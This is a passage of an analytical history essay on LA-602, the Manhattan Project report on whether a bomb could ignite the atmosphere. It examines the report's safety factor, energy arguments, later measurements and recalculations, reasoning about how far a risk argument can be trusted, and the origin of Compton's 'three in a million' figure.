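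Wiescher believes that experiments also supported the loss calculation. He writes that secret work for the Manhattan Project at a University of Notre Dame accelerator confirmed Compton's estimates of how much energy the fireball would radiate. The results were classified, and he relies partly on what the experimenters published later. His lecture slides, *Historical Developments and Moments in Nuclear Astrophysics*, describe more ordinary work at the same machine, which tested how radiation passed through materials for the project's reactors and how it affected them. The accelerator may have been used for both purposes, but measurements of electrons and X-rays could not supply the missing cross section for nitrogen.

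### What a safety factor of 1.6 means

LA-602 plots the loss against temperature as one curve and the gain as two, one for each assumption about the cross section. The loss curve lies above both gain curves throughout. With the more realistic cross section, the gap is enormous at low temperatures, where nitrogen hardly reacts, and it narrows quickly as more collisions clear the barrier. According to the abstract, the safety factor falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. It can fall little further after that, because most collisions already count as reactions. The gain can then grow only as fast as the nuclei speed up, and the loss grows at a similar rate.

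The safety factor of 1.6 applies to air more than a thousand times hotter than anything a fission bomb could produce, so it was not the safety margin at Trinity. At the temperatures a fission weapon reaches, the Coulomb barrier keeps practically all colliding nuclei from reacting, and the safety factor is enormous.

At 10 MeV, however, the safety factor of 1.6 is small. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a cross section of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have eliminated the margin. A factor of 1.6 might be acceptable if all the inputs were well known, but these physicists had calculated theirs from a cross section that nobody had measured. They wrote that better experimental knowledge of it was desirable, even though they doubted that air could reach such a temperature.

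The same figures imply that the limited supply of energy provides a further safety margin, beyond the one from the rates. If all the nitrogen in a region of air reacted, it would release just under 9 MeV for each nucleus. But in a gas at 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, and its seven electrons together hold about another 8 MeV. Burning air would therefore release too little energy to heat the next layer to 10 MeV. A bomb might heat the first region to that temperature, but a reaction spreading beyond the bomb's reach would have to run at lower temperatures, where the safety factor is larger.

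### The 57-metre sphere

After treating hot air in general, LA-602 considers in its final part what a bomb could do. A bomb can make a small volume of air much hotter than a large one, so the physicists first had to decide how much air it would need to heat. If the hot region is too small, fast particles from the reactions escape before passing on their energy, and the region cools. The physicists estimated how far such particles travel in air and used this to put the smallest workable radius at 57 metres. They again chose an estimate that made ignition seem easier, because it gave a smaller sphere, which would take less energy to heat.

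A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. Heating the nuclei to a temperature of 10 MeV takes 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV in total. The electrons, at a temperature of about half an MeV, would have an average energy of about 1.2 MeV each, adding another 3.5 × 10³² MeV. Heating the whole sphere would therefore take about 9.5 × 10³² MeV.

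Later estimates raise Trinity's yield to about 21,000 tons of TNT, or 5.5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the sphere to 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, would take about 1.7 million times as much energy. If all of Trinity's energy had gone into warming that much air evenly, the air would have reached something like 10,000 degrees.

A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 4.3 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits, so Trinity's energy came from the fission of a little over one kilogram. The sphere would require the complete fission of more than two million kilograms, with all the energy going into the air. That energy equals about 36 billion tons of TNT, more than seven hundred times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet test of 1961.

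Uranium and plutonium nuclei carry a very large charge, so the hot material inside a real fission bomb radiates strongly, and only a small part of the energy would be left to heat the nuclei of the air. The physicists thought that a bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous, because deuterium nuclei have too small a charge to make electrons radiate efficiently, and more of the energy would therefore leave the bomb as fast particles.

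The previous October, Teller had argued to Fermi that the Super would concentrate energy no more densely than an atomic bomb. That is compatible with the statement in LA-602, which concerns the form in which the energy is released rather than its density. But the comparison in LA-602 is less favourable to the Super, which Teller wanted to build, and it appears in a technical report that few people outside the laboratory would read.

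The abstract gives the size of bomb needed as more than 1,000 cubic metres. This must be the volume of the bomb, because the sphere of heated air is hundreds of times larger. The figure is reasonable for a deuterium bomb. Liquid deuterium has such a low density that, even if every nucleus burned, the amount needed to heat the sphere would fill between 2,000 and 3,000 cubic metres, about the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

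The example shows much more decisively than the safety factor that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere. Even if the physicists had been wrong about the radius of the sphere by a factor of ten, and so about its volume by a factor of a thousand, a bomb like Trinity would still have been too small by a factor of more than a thousand. But this argument depends on the size of the bomb. It does not rule out ignition by a larger bomb built later, and Teller was already trying to design one with no obvious upper limit on its size.

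### What happens when the hot region grows

For very large bombs, the physicists relied on another process, the inverse Compton effect, which they had left out when calculating the safety factor of 1.6. The same effect had helped to defeat Teller's scheme for burning deuterium in 1942.

X-rays leave a small region of hot air without hitting anything. In a larger region, each photon (a packet of X-rays) is likely to collide with electrons on the way out and take energy from them. The cooled electrons then draw more heat from the nuclei.

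The effect of scattering grows quickly with the size of the hot region. In air of ordinary density, a low-energy X-ray travels about 40 metres between collisions with electrons, and a more energetic one perhaps twice as far. The smallest sphere that could sustain the reaction has a radius of 57 metres, so scattering begins to matter at that size. Each collision sends the photon in a random direction, so if the hot layer becomes ten times as thick, the photon undergoes about a hundred times as many collisions before it escapes.

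LA-602 models a reaction that starts in a sphere and moves outward as a shell. Once the shell is large enough, any small part of it is nearly flat, so the physicists treated it as a plane wave of burning air. They calculated that scattering would begin to weaken the wave after it had travelled about a hundred metres, far less than the depth of the atmosphere.

LA-602 supports the strongest claim in its abstract by considering a gigantic bomb. It accepts that such a bomb might heat enough air to 10 MeV, where the energy loss exceeds the gain by only a little. But in a region that large, scattering would add to the loss, and the burning wave would lose more energy the farther it went. A bigger bomb would therefore make the hot region lose heat more effectively, even as it gave the reaction a bigger start.

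This argument is good because it uses the feature that made large bombs frightening as a reason why they could not ignite the air, but it is also the most complicated in the report. The safety factor compares two rates in a uniform gas, whereas this argument depends on how a wave of burning air would move, how thick it would be and how photons would scatter through it. The physicists admitted that their numbers here might be somewhat wrong. They were confident only that scattering must eventually stop the wave, provided that it was a simple plane wave.

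### The last page

The report ends less confidently than it begins. After explaining how scattering would stop a plane wave, the physicists wrote that there remained a "distant probability" that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going in the atmosphere. They gave no example of such a mode and did not estimate how likely it was. Later quotations often have "possibility" instead of "probability".

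They also warned that even if a reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air might be "catastrophic on a world-wide scale". The warning was justified, because all the nitrogen within 300 metres of an explosion would release about 1.6 million megatons if it fused. On the report's most dangerous assumptions, a nitrogen nucleus at 10 MeV would react within about seven microseconds on average. A heated region might therefore burn much of its nitrogen before it cooled, even with a safety factor above 1, which means only that the reaction cannot sustain itself.

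The authors concluded that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. They called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The abstract is much firmer. It states that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature and that scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", although its opening sentence states only that no self-propagating reaction is "likely" to start. An official who read only the first page would have concluded that there was no danger, without learning that the argument was complicated and that its most important number had no experimental basis.

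The two passages partly answer different questions. The abstract gives the result of the calculation, in which scattering stops a simple burning wave. On the last page, the authors considered whether air might burn in a way the calculation doesn't describe, a doubt that can remain even when the arithmetic is certain. The abstract mentions neither this doubt nor the request for more work, which were what a person deciding whether to test a much larger bomb most needed to know.

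Teller later left out the report's qualifications as well. In the mid-1950s, Time's *The Work of Many Men* quoted him as saying that Konopinski had "proved" that a fusion reaction could not spread "under any circumstances", in the air or in the ocean. He dated this proof to the early days of Los Alamos, at least two years before he and Konopinski called for further work in LA-602. If they had had such a proof during the war, they probably would not have described the experimental basis as unsatisfactory in August 1946. Teller was more likely remembering the conclusion without its qualifications. By the time he spoke, physicists at Oak Ridge had begun the measurements requested in the report.

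## Whether the calculation could have been wrong

Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability of ignition requires judging how far the physicists' inputs might have been from the true values, especially the cross section. They used 2 barns, and a value of 3.2 barns would have removed the margin. The factor alone doesn't show that the atmosphere narrowly escaped ignition.

If 2 barns had been Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's best guess, as likely to be too low as too high, and such guesses were typically out by a factor of two, the chance of a true value above 3.2 barns would have been about one in four. If their best guess had instead been half a barn, typically out by a factor of 1.5, and they had used 2 barns to be safe, the chance would have been about one in 400,000, with the same safety factor of 1.6. They were much closer to the second case, because they chose 2 barns as roughly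 the most that the size of the nuclei would allow.

The calculation's other exaggerations widen the safety margin further. If the true cross section averaged 1 barn and the average reaction released 12 MeV instead of 17.7, the real ratio of energy loss to energy gain would have been about 4.7. An estimate of the probability of ignition also has to include how hot the bomb could make the air, and Trinity could not have heated it to anything like 10 MeV.

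Physicists call this way of choosing inputs conservative, but they also used the word in the opposite sense, as Ord (2022) shows in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first conceived of one, thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. LA-602 is conservative in Szilard's sense, which is the right one when the stakes are this high. But exaggerating the quantities in a calculation can't make up for a process that the physicists might not have thought to include.

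### The probability that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, dealt with this problem in general form. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and wrote

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Of these quantities, a safety calculation provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the others. The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, which makes P(X|A) and therefore the first term zero, so all the remaining risk is in the second term.

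Take a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 100 chance that the air ignites if it is. Then

P(X) = 0 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of that size is equivalent, in expected deaths, to the certain loss of about 23,000 of them, before counting anyone born later. An argument that ignition is impossible can therefore leave a risk that most people would want to hear about.

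Both inputs are illustrative, though some evidence supports the 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. They also cite studies showing that hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. They conclude that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable guess. At that rate, a chain of thirty calculations would contain at least one mistake about 3 per cent of the time.

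So the chance that LA-602 as a whole contains a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Most flaws would not matter, however, because an error in the second decimal place cannot make up a million-fold shortfall. The 1 in 100 is meant to allow for this, as the share of possible flaws that would let the air burn. That share is much harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

When a stated probability is already close to zero, practically any correction will raise it, as Ord and colleagues reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily have made the danger look too large. But the correction might still be tiny. For the calculation to have been fatally wrong about Trinity, nitrogen would have had to react at temperatures where the Coulomb barrier stops almost every collision, or something would have had to make up an energy shortfall of more than a factor of a million. A one in 100 chance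 of such an error seems too high. It seems less obviously too high for a bomb a thousand times as powerful, so the same calculation can deserve different amounts of trust depending on the bomb.

The same logic rules out claims of very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, cites a physicist who put the chance of one feared collider accident below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number. Teller's later estimate of "one in many trillions" for igniting the atmosphere has the same weakness.

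### Where a flaw could have been

Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into three kinds. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. As an example of a calculation mistake, they cite the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

The theory behind LA-602 was strong. Bethe argued in 1946 that the nuclei in bomb-heated air move with less energy than physicists normally used in the laboratory, and that Gamow's account of tunnelling had agreed with every measurement on light nuclei at low energies. He admitted that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that the theory was false somewhere, but said all of them would consider an atomic war immeasurably more likely. He was probably right, but the greater likelihood of war doesn't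 make ignition less likely. His point about laboratory energies applied to air at a million degrees, but not to air at 10 MeV, where LA-602 found its smallest margin.

The model was more open to error. The physicists had to decide which reactions to count, treat the hot air as a uniform gas, and describe the spreading reaction as a simple wave. Their closing remark about a "less simple mode of burning" expressed doubt about the model. If LA-602 was unsound, the fault was probably in these choices.

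### How far separate reasons reduce the risk

According to Ord and colleagues, adding a second argument helps even though it might also be flawed, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. With the same 1 in 100 chance of ignition if both fail, the risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million.

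By 1946 the physicists had at least four reasons for thinking the air was safe.

| Reason | What it rests on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | Assumed cross section, theory of bremsstrahlung | A reaction or a way of burning left out of the model |
| The Coulomb barrier prevents nearly all reactions at the temperatures a bomb produces | Theory of tunnelling | Nuclei that react unusually easily at low energy |
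| A bomb has too little energy to heat a large enough sphere of air | Conservation of energy, range of fast particles | A reaction that runs at a much lower temperature |
| Stars contain the same elements and have not burned them explosively | Astronomical observation | Stars much cooler inside than astronomers believed |

Two nuclei sometimes react far more readily at one energy, called a resonance, and Bethe thought an unknown resonance was the greatest danger in estimates of this kind. He wrote that even a calculation assuming the strongest possible resonance fell many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. For water at 20 million degrees, he estimated that the energy radiated would exceed the energy produced by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

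He treated the stars only as supplementary evidence, because their internal temperatures came from theory. Only a large error in those temperatures would matter, though, and unlike the other reasons, the evidence from the stars also covers reactions that nobody had thought of. If nitrogen or oxygen could burn rapidly by some unknown route at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, which is well above the temperature of the air around a bomb, the stars would already have used them up or would be producing much more energy.

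The argument that a bomb has too little energy to ignite the atmosphere depends heavily on the air being thin. In a denser material, fast particles stop sooner, so the smallest sphere that could sustain a reaction shrinks, and the energy needed to heat it falls with the square of the density. Water is about 800 times as dense as air. If the same rule held in water, LA-602's 57-metre sphere would shrink to about 7 centimetres and contain little more than a kilogram of water. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 50,000 tons of TNT, less than three times Trinity's yield. The comparison is rough, since water contains no nitrogen, but it shows that the limit on a bomb's energy offered little protection in an underwater test.

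Bethe had another reason, which still applied under water. The firing mechanism, the neutron reflector and other inert parts of a bomb weigh many times more than its nuclear explosive, so they absorb much of the energy before it reaches the surroundings. A bomb can release enough energy to heat a kilogram of water to 10 MeV, but it cannot deliver all of it to one kilogram. Even so, Wiescher and Langanke report that the estimated safety margin was even smaller for underwater tests, because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen.

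The arguments could fail for different reasons, but they are not fully independent. The same small circle of men developed them in secret, so a blind spot could have affected more than one. If the second argument fails in one of every ten cases where the first fails, the two together leave a risk of 1 in a million, a hundred times the risk if they were independent. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to build the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem from scratch. Neither would have required revealing the secret outside the project.

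For Trinity, the size of the margins matters more than the overlap between the reasons. Judged on what the physicists could have known in 1945, the risk was probably far below 1 in 100,000, though nobody can give a defensible figure for how far below.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Ord and colleagues put the predicted yield at 4 to 8 megatons, and Ord later put it at 5. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

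The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers at Los Alamos counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 apart into tritium, an alpha particle and another neutron. That reaction absorbs energy, but it made the explosion larger because the extra tritium fused and the extra neutrons caused further reactions.

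Ord and colleagues classify the Bravo error as a failure of the model. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their list of reactions was incomplete. Ord uses the error to question how far anyone should have trusted the same community's earlier assurance about the atmosphere, since Bravo's designers had spent much longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion. He argues that the chance of a major error in the atmospheric calculation should have been below 1 per cent, and that an error in "a somewhat similar situation" makes it hard to be confident that it was.

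Bravo shows that excellent physicists could miss an important reaction, and that the mistake could make the result more dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how often they made such mistakes. If weapons physicists made ten calculations of similar difficulty, each with a 1 per cent chance of a major error, there would still be a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one went wrong. Bravo is also famous because it went wrong, so it isn't a fair sample of their work.

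Bravo's designers, who were trying to predict a yield, set the contribution of lithium-7 to zero, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to set an upper limit and assumed that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Their cross-section of 2 barns would therefore already have included any reaction between two nitrogen nuclei that they had overlooked. They could not have underestimated the energy by much either. Even if every collision had produced silicon, which releases the most energy, and all 27 MeV had stayed in the air as heat, the loss at 10 MeV would still have exceeded the gain by about 5 per cent.

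This protection doesn't cover reactions between other nuclei, or any further reactions the products might cause. Bravo's unexpected extra yield came from such a sequence, in which neutrons made tritium and the tritium made more neutrons. LA-602 dealt with secondary reactions in a few paragraphs. The measurements it relied on left plenty of room for error, but a mistake like Bravo's would have been easiest to make there.

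Wiescher, interviewed in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), describes a smaller oversight of this sort. He says Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not consider that neutrons from the bombs would turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which later tests spread throughout the living world. The reaction could never have ignited the air because it releases little energy and uses up the neutron, but it was a worldwide effect involving the same gas they had studied.

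Bravo's yield was roughly two to four times the prediction. An error of that size in the fusion rate would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV. It would have made no practical difference at Trinity, because the bomb released far less energy than was needed to heat the 57-metre sphere. That margin was much smaller by 1954, when Bravo released about 1/2,400 of the required energy instead of the roughly 1/7,000 its designers had expected.

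### Measuring the cross section

LA-602 had called for experiments, and physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee carried them out in the early 1950s. According to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that had separated uranium during the war, Alexander Zucker spent about nine months building a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles in a spiral, inside the magnet of one of the old uranium separators. The machine accelerated nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons, which Zucker and Harry Reynolds used to measure how readily nitrogen reacts.

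The Oak Ridge group found that the cross section for collisions between nitrogen nuclei was too small to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke also report that the measured fusion cross section was below the geometric value in LA-602. Later measurements put the peak cross section for nitrogen at around 1 barn, which on its own would raise the safety factor at 10 MeV from 1.6 to about 3.2. The Oak Ridge group also studied collisions between oxygen nuclei, because physicists had begun to ask whether a thermonuclear bomb might ignite the ocean.

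Zucker later said that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular result tend to reach it. The secrecy happened to reduce this risk, because an experimenter who doesn't know which result is reassuring can't lean towards it. According to Y-12's account, Zucker and Reynolds drew the conclusion about the atmosphere themselves, so they must have learned or guessed the purpose at some point.

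Reynolds, Scott and Zucker published work from this programme in an open journal in September 1953 (*Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*), ten months after the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device. The group may have passed results to the weapons laboratories earlier. If it didn't, the government tested that device, which was hundreds of times more powerful than Trinity, without the measurement that LA-602 had called "highly desirable".

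The experiments replaced the least certain number in LA-602 with a measured value. They could not show whether the physicists had described the burning of air correctly, which was the other reason the physicists gave for wanting more work.

### Weaver and Wood's analysis

In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, publicly called for someone to repeat the calculation on a modern computer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a new analysis from the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*.

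Weaver and Wood asked what any nuclear detonation would need to travel arbitrarily far through a layer of gas or liquid. If a condition is truly necessary and air fails to meet it, nobody has to think of every way air might burn and calculate each one. They considered waves in which the matter and radiation are at similar temperatures, and waves in which the matter is much hotter. LA-602 had dismissed the first kind in a few lines and concentrated on the second. They also examined whether chains of fusion reactions, in which the products of one set off the next, could keep a wave going. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

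They also calculated how much deuterium the ocean would need for a detonation to spread through it. In seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. The proportion would have to be twenty times higher, one in 300, and even then starting the detonation would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet test of 1961.

This is a much more satisfying kind of safety margin than 1.6, because it measures how far the real world is from one in which the danger exists. The risk still isn't exactly zero, because "under any circumstances" is a claim about P(X|A), and Weaver and Wood could have made a mistake too. Wood was also a protégé of Teller, who had helped to found their laboratory, so they were not complete outsiders. But they used a different method, more than thirty years later, and published it where any physicist could look for errors.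 The chance that all of this work on the atmosphere is wrong in the same dangerous direction must be very small.

### Why survival proves so little

None of the hundreds of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere has ignited it, though some were thousands of times as powerful as Trinity. This settles the question for bombs of those sizes, because whether air ignites under given conditions depends on fixed physical laws and not on luck.

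The world's survival is weak evidence that the calculation was good, because the test would have left the atmosphere intact whether the argument was careful or careless. In July 1945, a physicist who believed that ignition was impossible would have expected the world to survive. A physicist who gave ignition a 1 in 100 chance would have expected the same with 99 per cent confidence. Survival therefore favours the first view over the second by a ratio of only 100 to 99.

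Ord and colleagues also note, following a 2005 paper on particle accelerators by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, that people can look back only on disasters that left survivors. If physicists on many planets had relied on calculations like this one, and half of those calculations had been wrong, every surviving civilisation would still remember a success. The historical record of arguments about the end of the world will therefore contain no failures, however unreliable such arguments are. Castle Bravo is valuable evidence partly because its mistake was small enough for people to survive and study.

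The better evidence comes from effects much smaller than a catastrophe. If one in a million of the nitrogen nuclei within 57 metres of the Trinity bomb had fused, they would have released as much energy as 10,000 tons of TNT, about half the bomb's yield. Physicists could have detected this by comparing the force of the blast with the amount of fission they inferred from the debris. Ord and colleagues recommend this sort of check, which tests a theory of rare disasters on its predictions of smaller, more common events. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", and that the models turned out to be pretty good. The measurements at Oak Ridge are a much better reason to agree with him than the fact that humanity survived.

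## Compton's figure of three in a million

Popular accounts of the Trinity test often put the danger of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Arthur Compton, and by her account three in a million was the highest risk at which he would have let the project continue. People who later repeated the number usually took it for the physicists' estimate of the risk.

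### The memoir and the article

Compton had published his own account three years earlier, in *Atomic Quest*. He wrote that when he and Oppenheimer met at the lake, they agreed that nobody must ever make an atomic bomb unless the theorists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. The condition, as he stated it, includes no probability.

In the passage of Buck's article that Inside Science reprints, Compton would not proceed if calculation proved the chances of vaporising the earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck then wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued. In this account, the number was a risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe that Compton would accept.

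The two conditions also place the burden of proof differently. In the memoir, the work has to stop unless somebody shows that the bomb is safe, whereas in Buck's wording it stops only if somebody proves that the danger is above the limit, so an inconclusive calculation would let the work go on. Buck may not have intended this, and Nautilus, in retelling her story, reverses the condition again, so that the project could proceed only if the calculated chance was below three in a million.

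### How far to trust Buck

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account of the interview. Nautilus points out that she had no scientific background, that The American Weekly was created by William Randolph Hearst, whose newspapers were notorious for poor research, and that many of the words she attributed to Compton repeat his memoir almost exactly. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Her article also probably gave the wrong year for the lakeside meeting.

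The copying casts less doubt on Buck's account than it seems to. Compton may have told her the story in the same words he had used in print, as people often do with stories they have told many times, or he may have given her the book. Her loose physics, such as the statement that hydrogen nuclei are "unstable", may also have come from him. Nothing in the condition that Compton stated in his memoir corresponds to the three in a million, so Buck probably didn't copy the figure from there. If so, either Compton told her something like it or she made it up.

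The number is weak evidence against outright invention, since a writer making up a tiny chance would more naturally have picked one in a million. Buck, who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, had also spent time on the subject. She published a novel about the scientists who built the bomb in the same year that her interview with Compton appeared. Compton lived until 1962, and nobody has produced a correction from him.

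The least believable part of her account is that the result came out "slightly less" than the limit. The physicists would first have had to turn their work into a probability, which LA-602 never does, and that probability would then have had to fall just under the limit Compton had chosen. If it could have fallen anywhere between one in ten and one in a trillion, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance of its falling less than 10 per cent below the limit would have been about 1 in 240. More likely, Compton mentioned a single number, perhaps to convey how small a risk he would have tolerated, and he or Buck used it as both the limit and the result.

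Compton probably did say something like three in a million to Buck. That is poor evidence that he had set such a limit in 1942, about seventeen years earlier, and no known wartime document contains the figure.

### Dudley and Bethe

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist who taught at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated the figure in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His call for a new calculation led to work at Livermore. The article described an explosion that would ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. Dudley cited Buck, but he wrote of "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million", which kept her remark about the result without explaining that three in a million was Compton's limit. The figure has mostly circulated as an estimate since.

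Bethe answered in the same journal in 1976. He called the claim nonsense and wrote, as Inside Science quotes him, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He added that he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but that there were enough good reasons against it without an untrue one.

Bethe's correction of Dudley was right. The physicists had compared rates of energy gain and loss, and nobody has found a calculation of theirs that yielded a probability. But Bethe was denying that anyone had estimated the risk at three in a million. Whether Compton had named that figure as the highest risk he would accept is a separate question that doesn't depend on nuclear physics.

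The statement that ignition is not a matter of probabilities is true in the sense that air either ignites under given conditions or doesn't, but the people who had to decide beforehand still had to judge how likely their reasoning was to be right. By 1976 Bethe had the Oak Ridge measurements and three decades of bomb tests to rely on, and he wrote as if the answer had been just as clear from the start.

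By then the Livermore laboratory had given the government a more detailed answer in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter from its director to an official at the federal energy agency. The letter declined to clear up Dudley's "confusion" about such things as "aether energy", but reported new computer calculations in which the physicists had deliberately made nitrogen far more reactive than it is. They assumed a cross section five times the geometric value for collisions above the Coulomb barrier, and held it at 1 barn down to energies more than a thousand times lower, where nitrogen almost never reacts. They simulated a trigger that released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond, from a device much lighter for its yield than they believed anyone could build. The simulated reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy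 of the explosion.

For the sea, Batzel's staff assumed more than a hundred times the real proportion of deuterium and an explosion of 500 megatons. Once the water near the explosion had cooled, fusion added another 0.006 per cent. Even a sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, would not sustain the reaction. Batzel concluded that sustained fusion in the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

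These results support Bethe much better than his own letter did. They also show why three in a million is such an odd answer to attribute to the physicists. This kind of calculation gives an amount of energy, which is either enough to sustain the reaction or too small by some factor. Converting that result into a probability requires a judgement about how far the inputs could be wrong. Batzel's staff made that judgement unnecessary by choosing inputs that nobody could think too low.

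Dudley accepted some of the criticism and raised further possibilities. Bernard Feld, the journal's editor, then closed the correspondence, remarking that another reply from Bethe might start a chain reaction "which we could probably not contain".

### From Ellsberg to the newspapers

People kept repeating the figure after the rebuttals, often without its source. In *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, a message to an internet mailing list, Clark (2001) wrote that he too had heard "3 parts in a million" but couldn't remember where.

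Daniel Ellsberg brought the figure to a larger audience. He discussed the danger at length in *The Doomsday Machine*, and in an interview, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he spoke of a chance of "three in a million or two in a million, as some thought". Like Dudley, he treated Compton's limit as someone's estimate of the risk. He also thought it was far lower than the risk the best-informed people feared. He said Fermi had put the chance at ten per cent because Fermi knew that the theorists might have overlooked an important reaction, as the designers of Castle Bravo later did.

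The evidence for Fermi's ten per cent is thin. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about the book, reproduces the remark on which Ellsberg relied. Fermi is supposed to have said that ignition would be a miracle and that he reckoned "the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent". The remark is phrased like a joke, and Fermi was offering bets on the end of the world at about the same time. If he had meant it, he would have been helping to run a test with an expected death toll of 230 million, and there is no account of him trying to delay it. Ellsberg's argument that the calculation might have left something out would be stronger without the ten per cent.

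Ellsberg had better evidence from David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history. According to the passage in *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction*, Hawkins told him firmly that before Trinity and the two bombings of Japan, the physicists had never confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. Yet Hawkins had written in the history that "science and common sense" assured that ignition was impossible. His recollection came decades later, through an author with a case to make, but it strengthens the suspicion that the history's firm wording reflects LA-602 rather than what the physicists knew before the bombs went off.

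Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) leaves out both Compton and his number. Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein instead, and later tells General Groves that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero". The scene is invented, but a careful physicist in July 1945 could more plausibly have said "near zero" than "three in a million", because the calculation was not precise enough to support a specific figure.

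In 2025 the figure changed again in press coverage of a proposed measure of the risk from advanced AI, named the Compton constant after him. The coverage gave the odds he had accepted as one in three million. The two figures are easy to confuse, but three in a million is about one in 333,000, which is nine times as high, so the mistake makes Compton look more cautious.

### Seven thousand expected deaths

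A three in a million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, although either everyone would have died or no one would.

The simplest defence of such a threshold is that the bomb might save more lives than that. If L is the number of people who would die in the catastrophe and B is the number the project can expect to save, a risk p is worth running as long as pL is smaller than B. The threshold is therefore

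p = B/L

With L at 2.3 billion, three in a million corresponds to a B of about 7,000. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. By this reckoning Compton's threshold was strict, because a bomb that could be expected to end the war even one day sooner would have justified a higher one.

B has to be a net figure, however. Anyone who defends the threshold by counting lives has to subtract the people the bomb killed from those it saved. Nautilus puts the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at 150,000 or more, over twenty times the expected deaths from ignition at Compton's limit, so using the bomb affects the count far more than the risk of testing it does.

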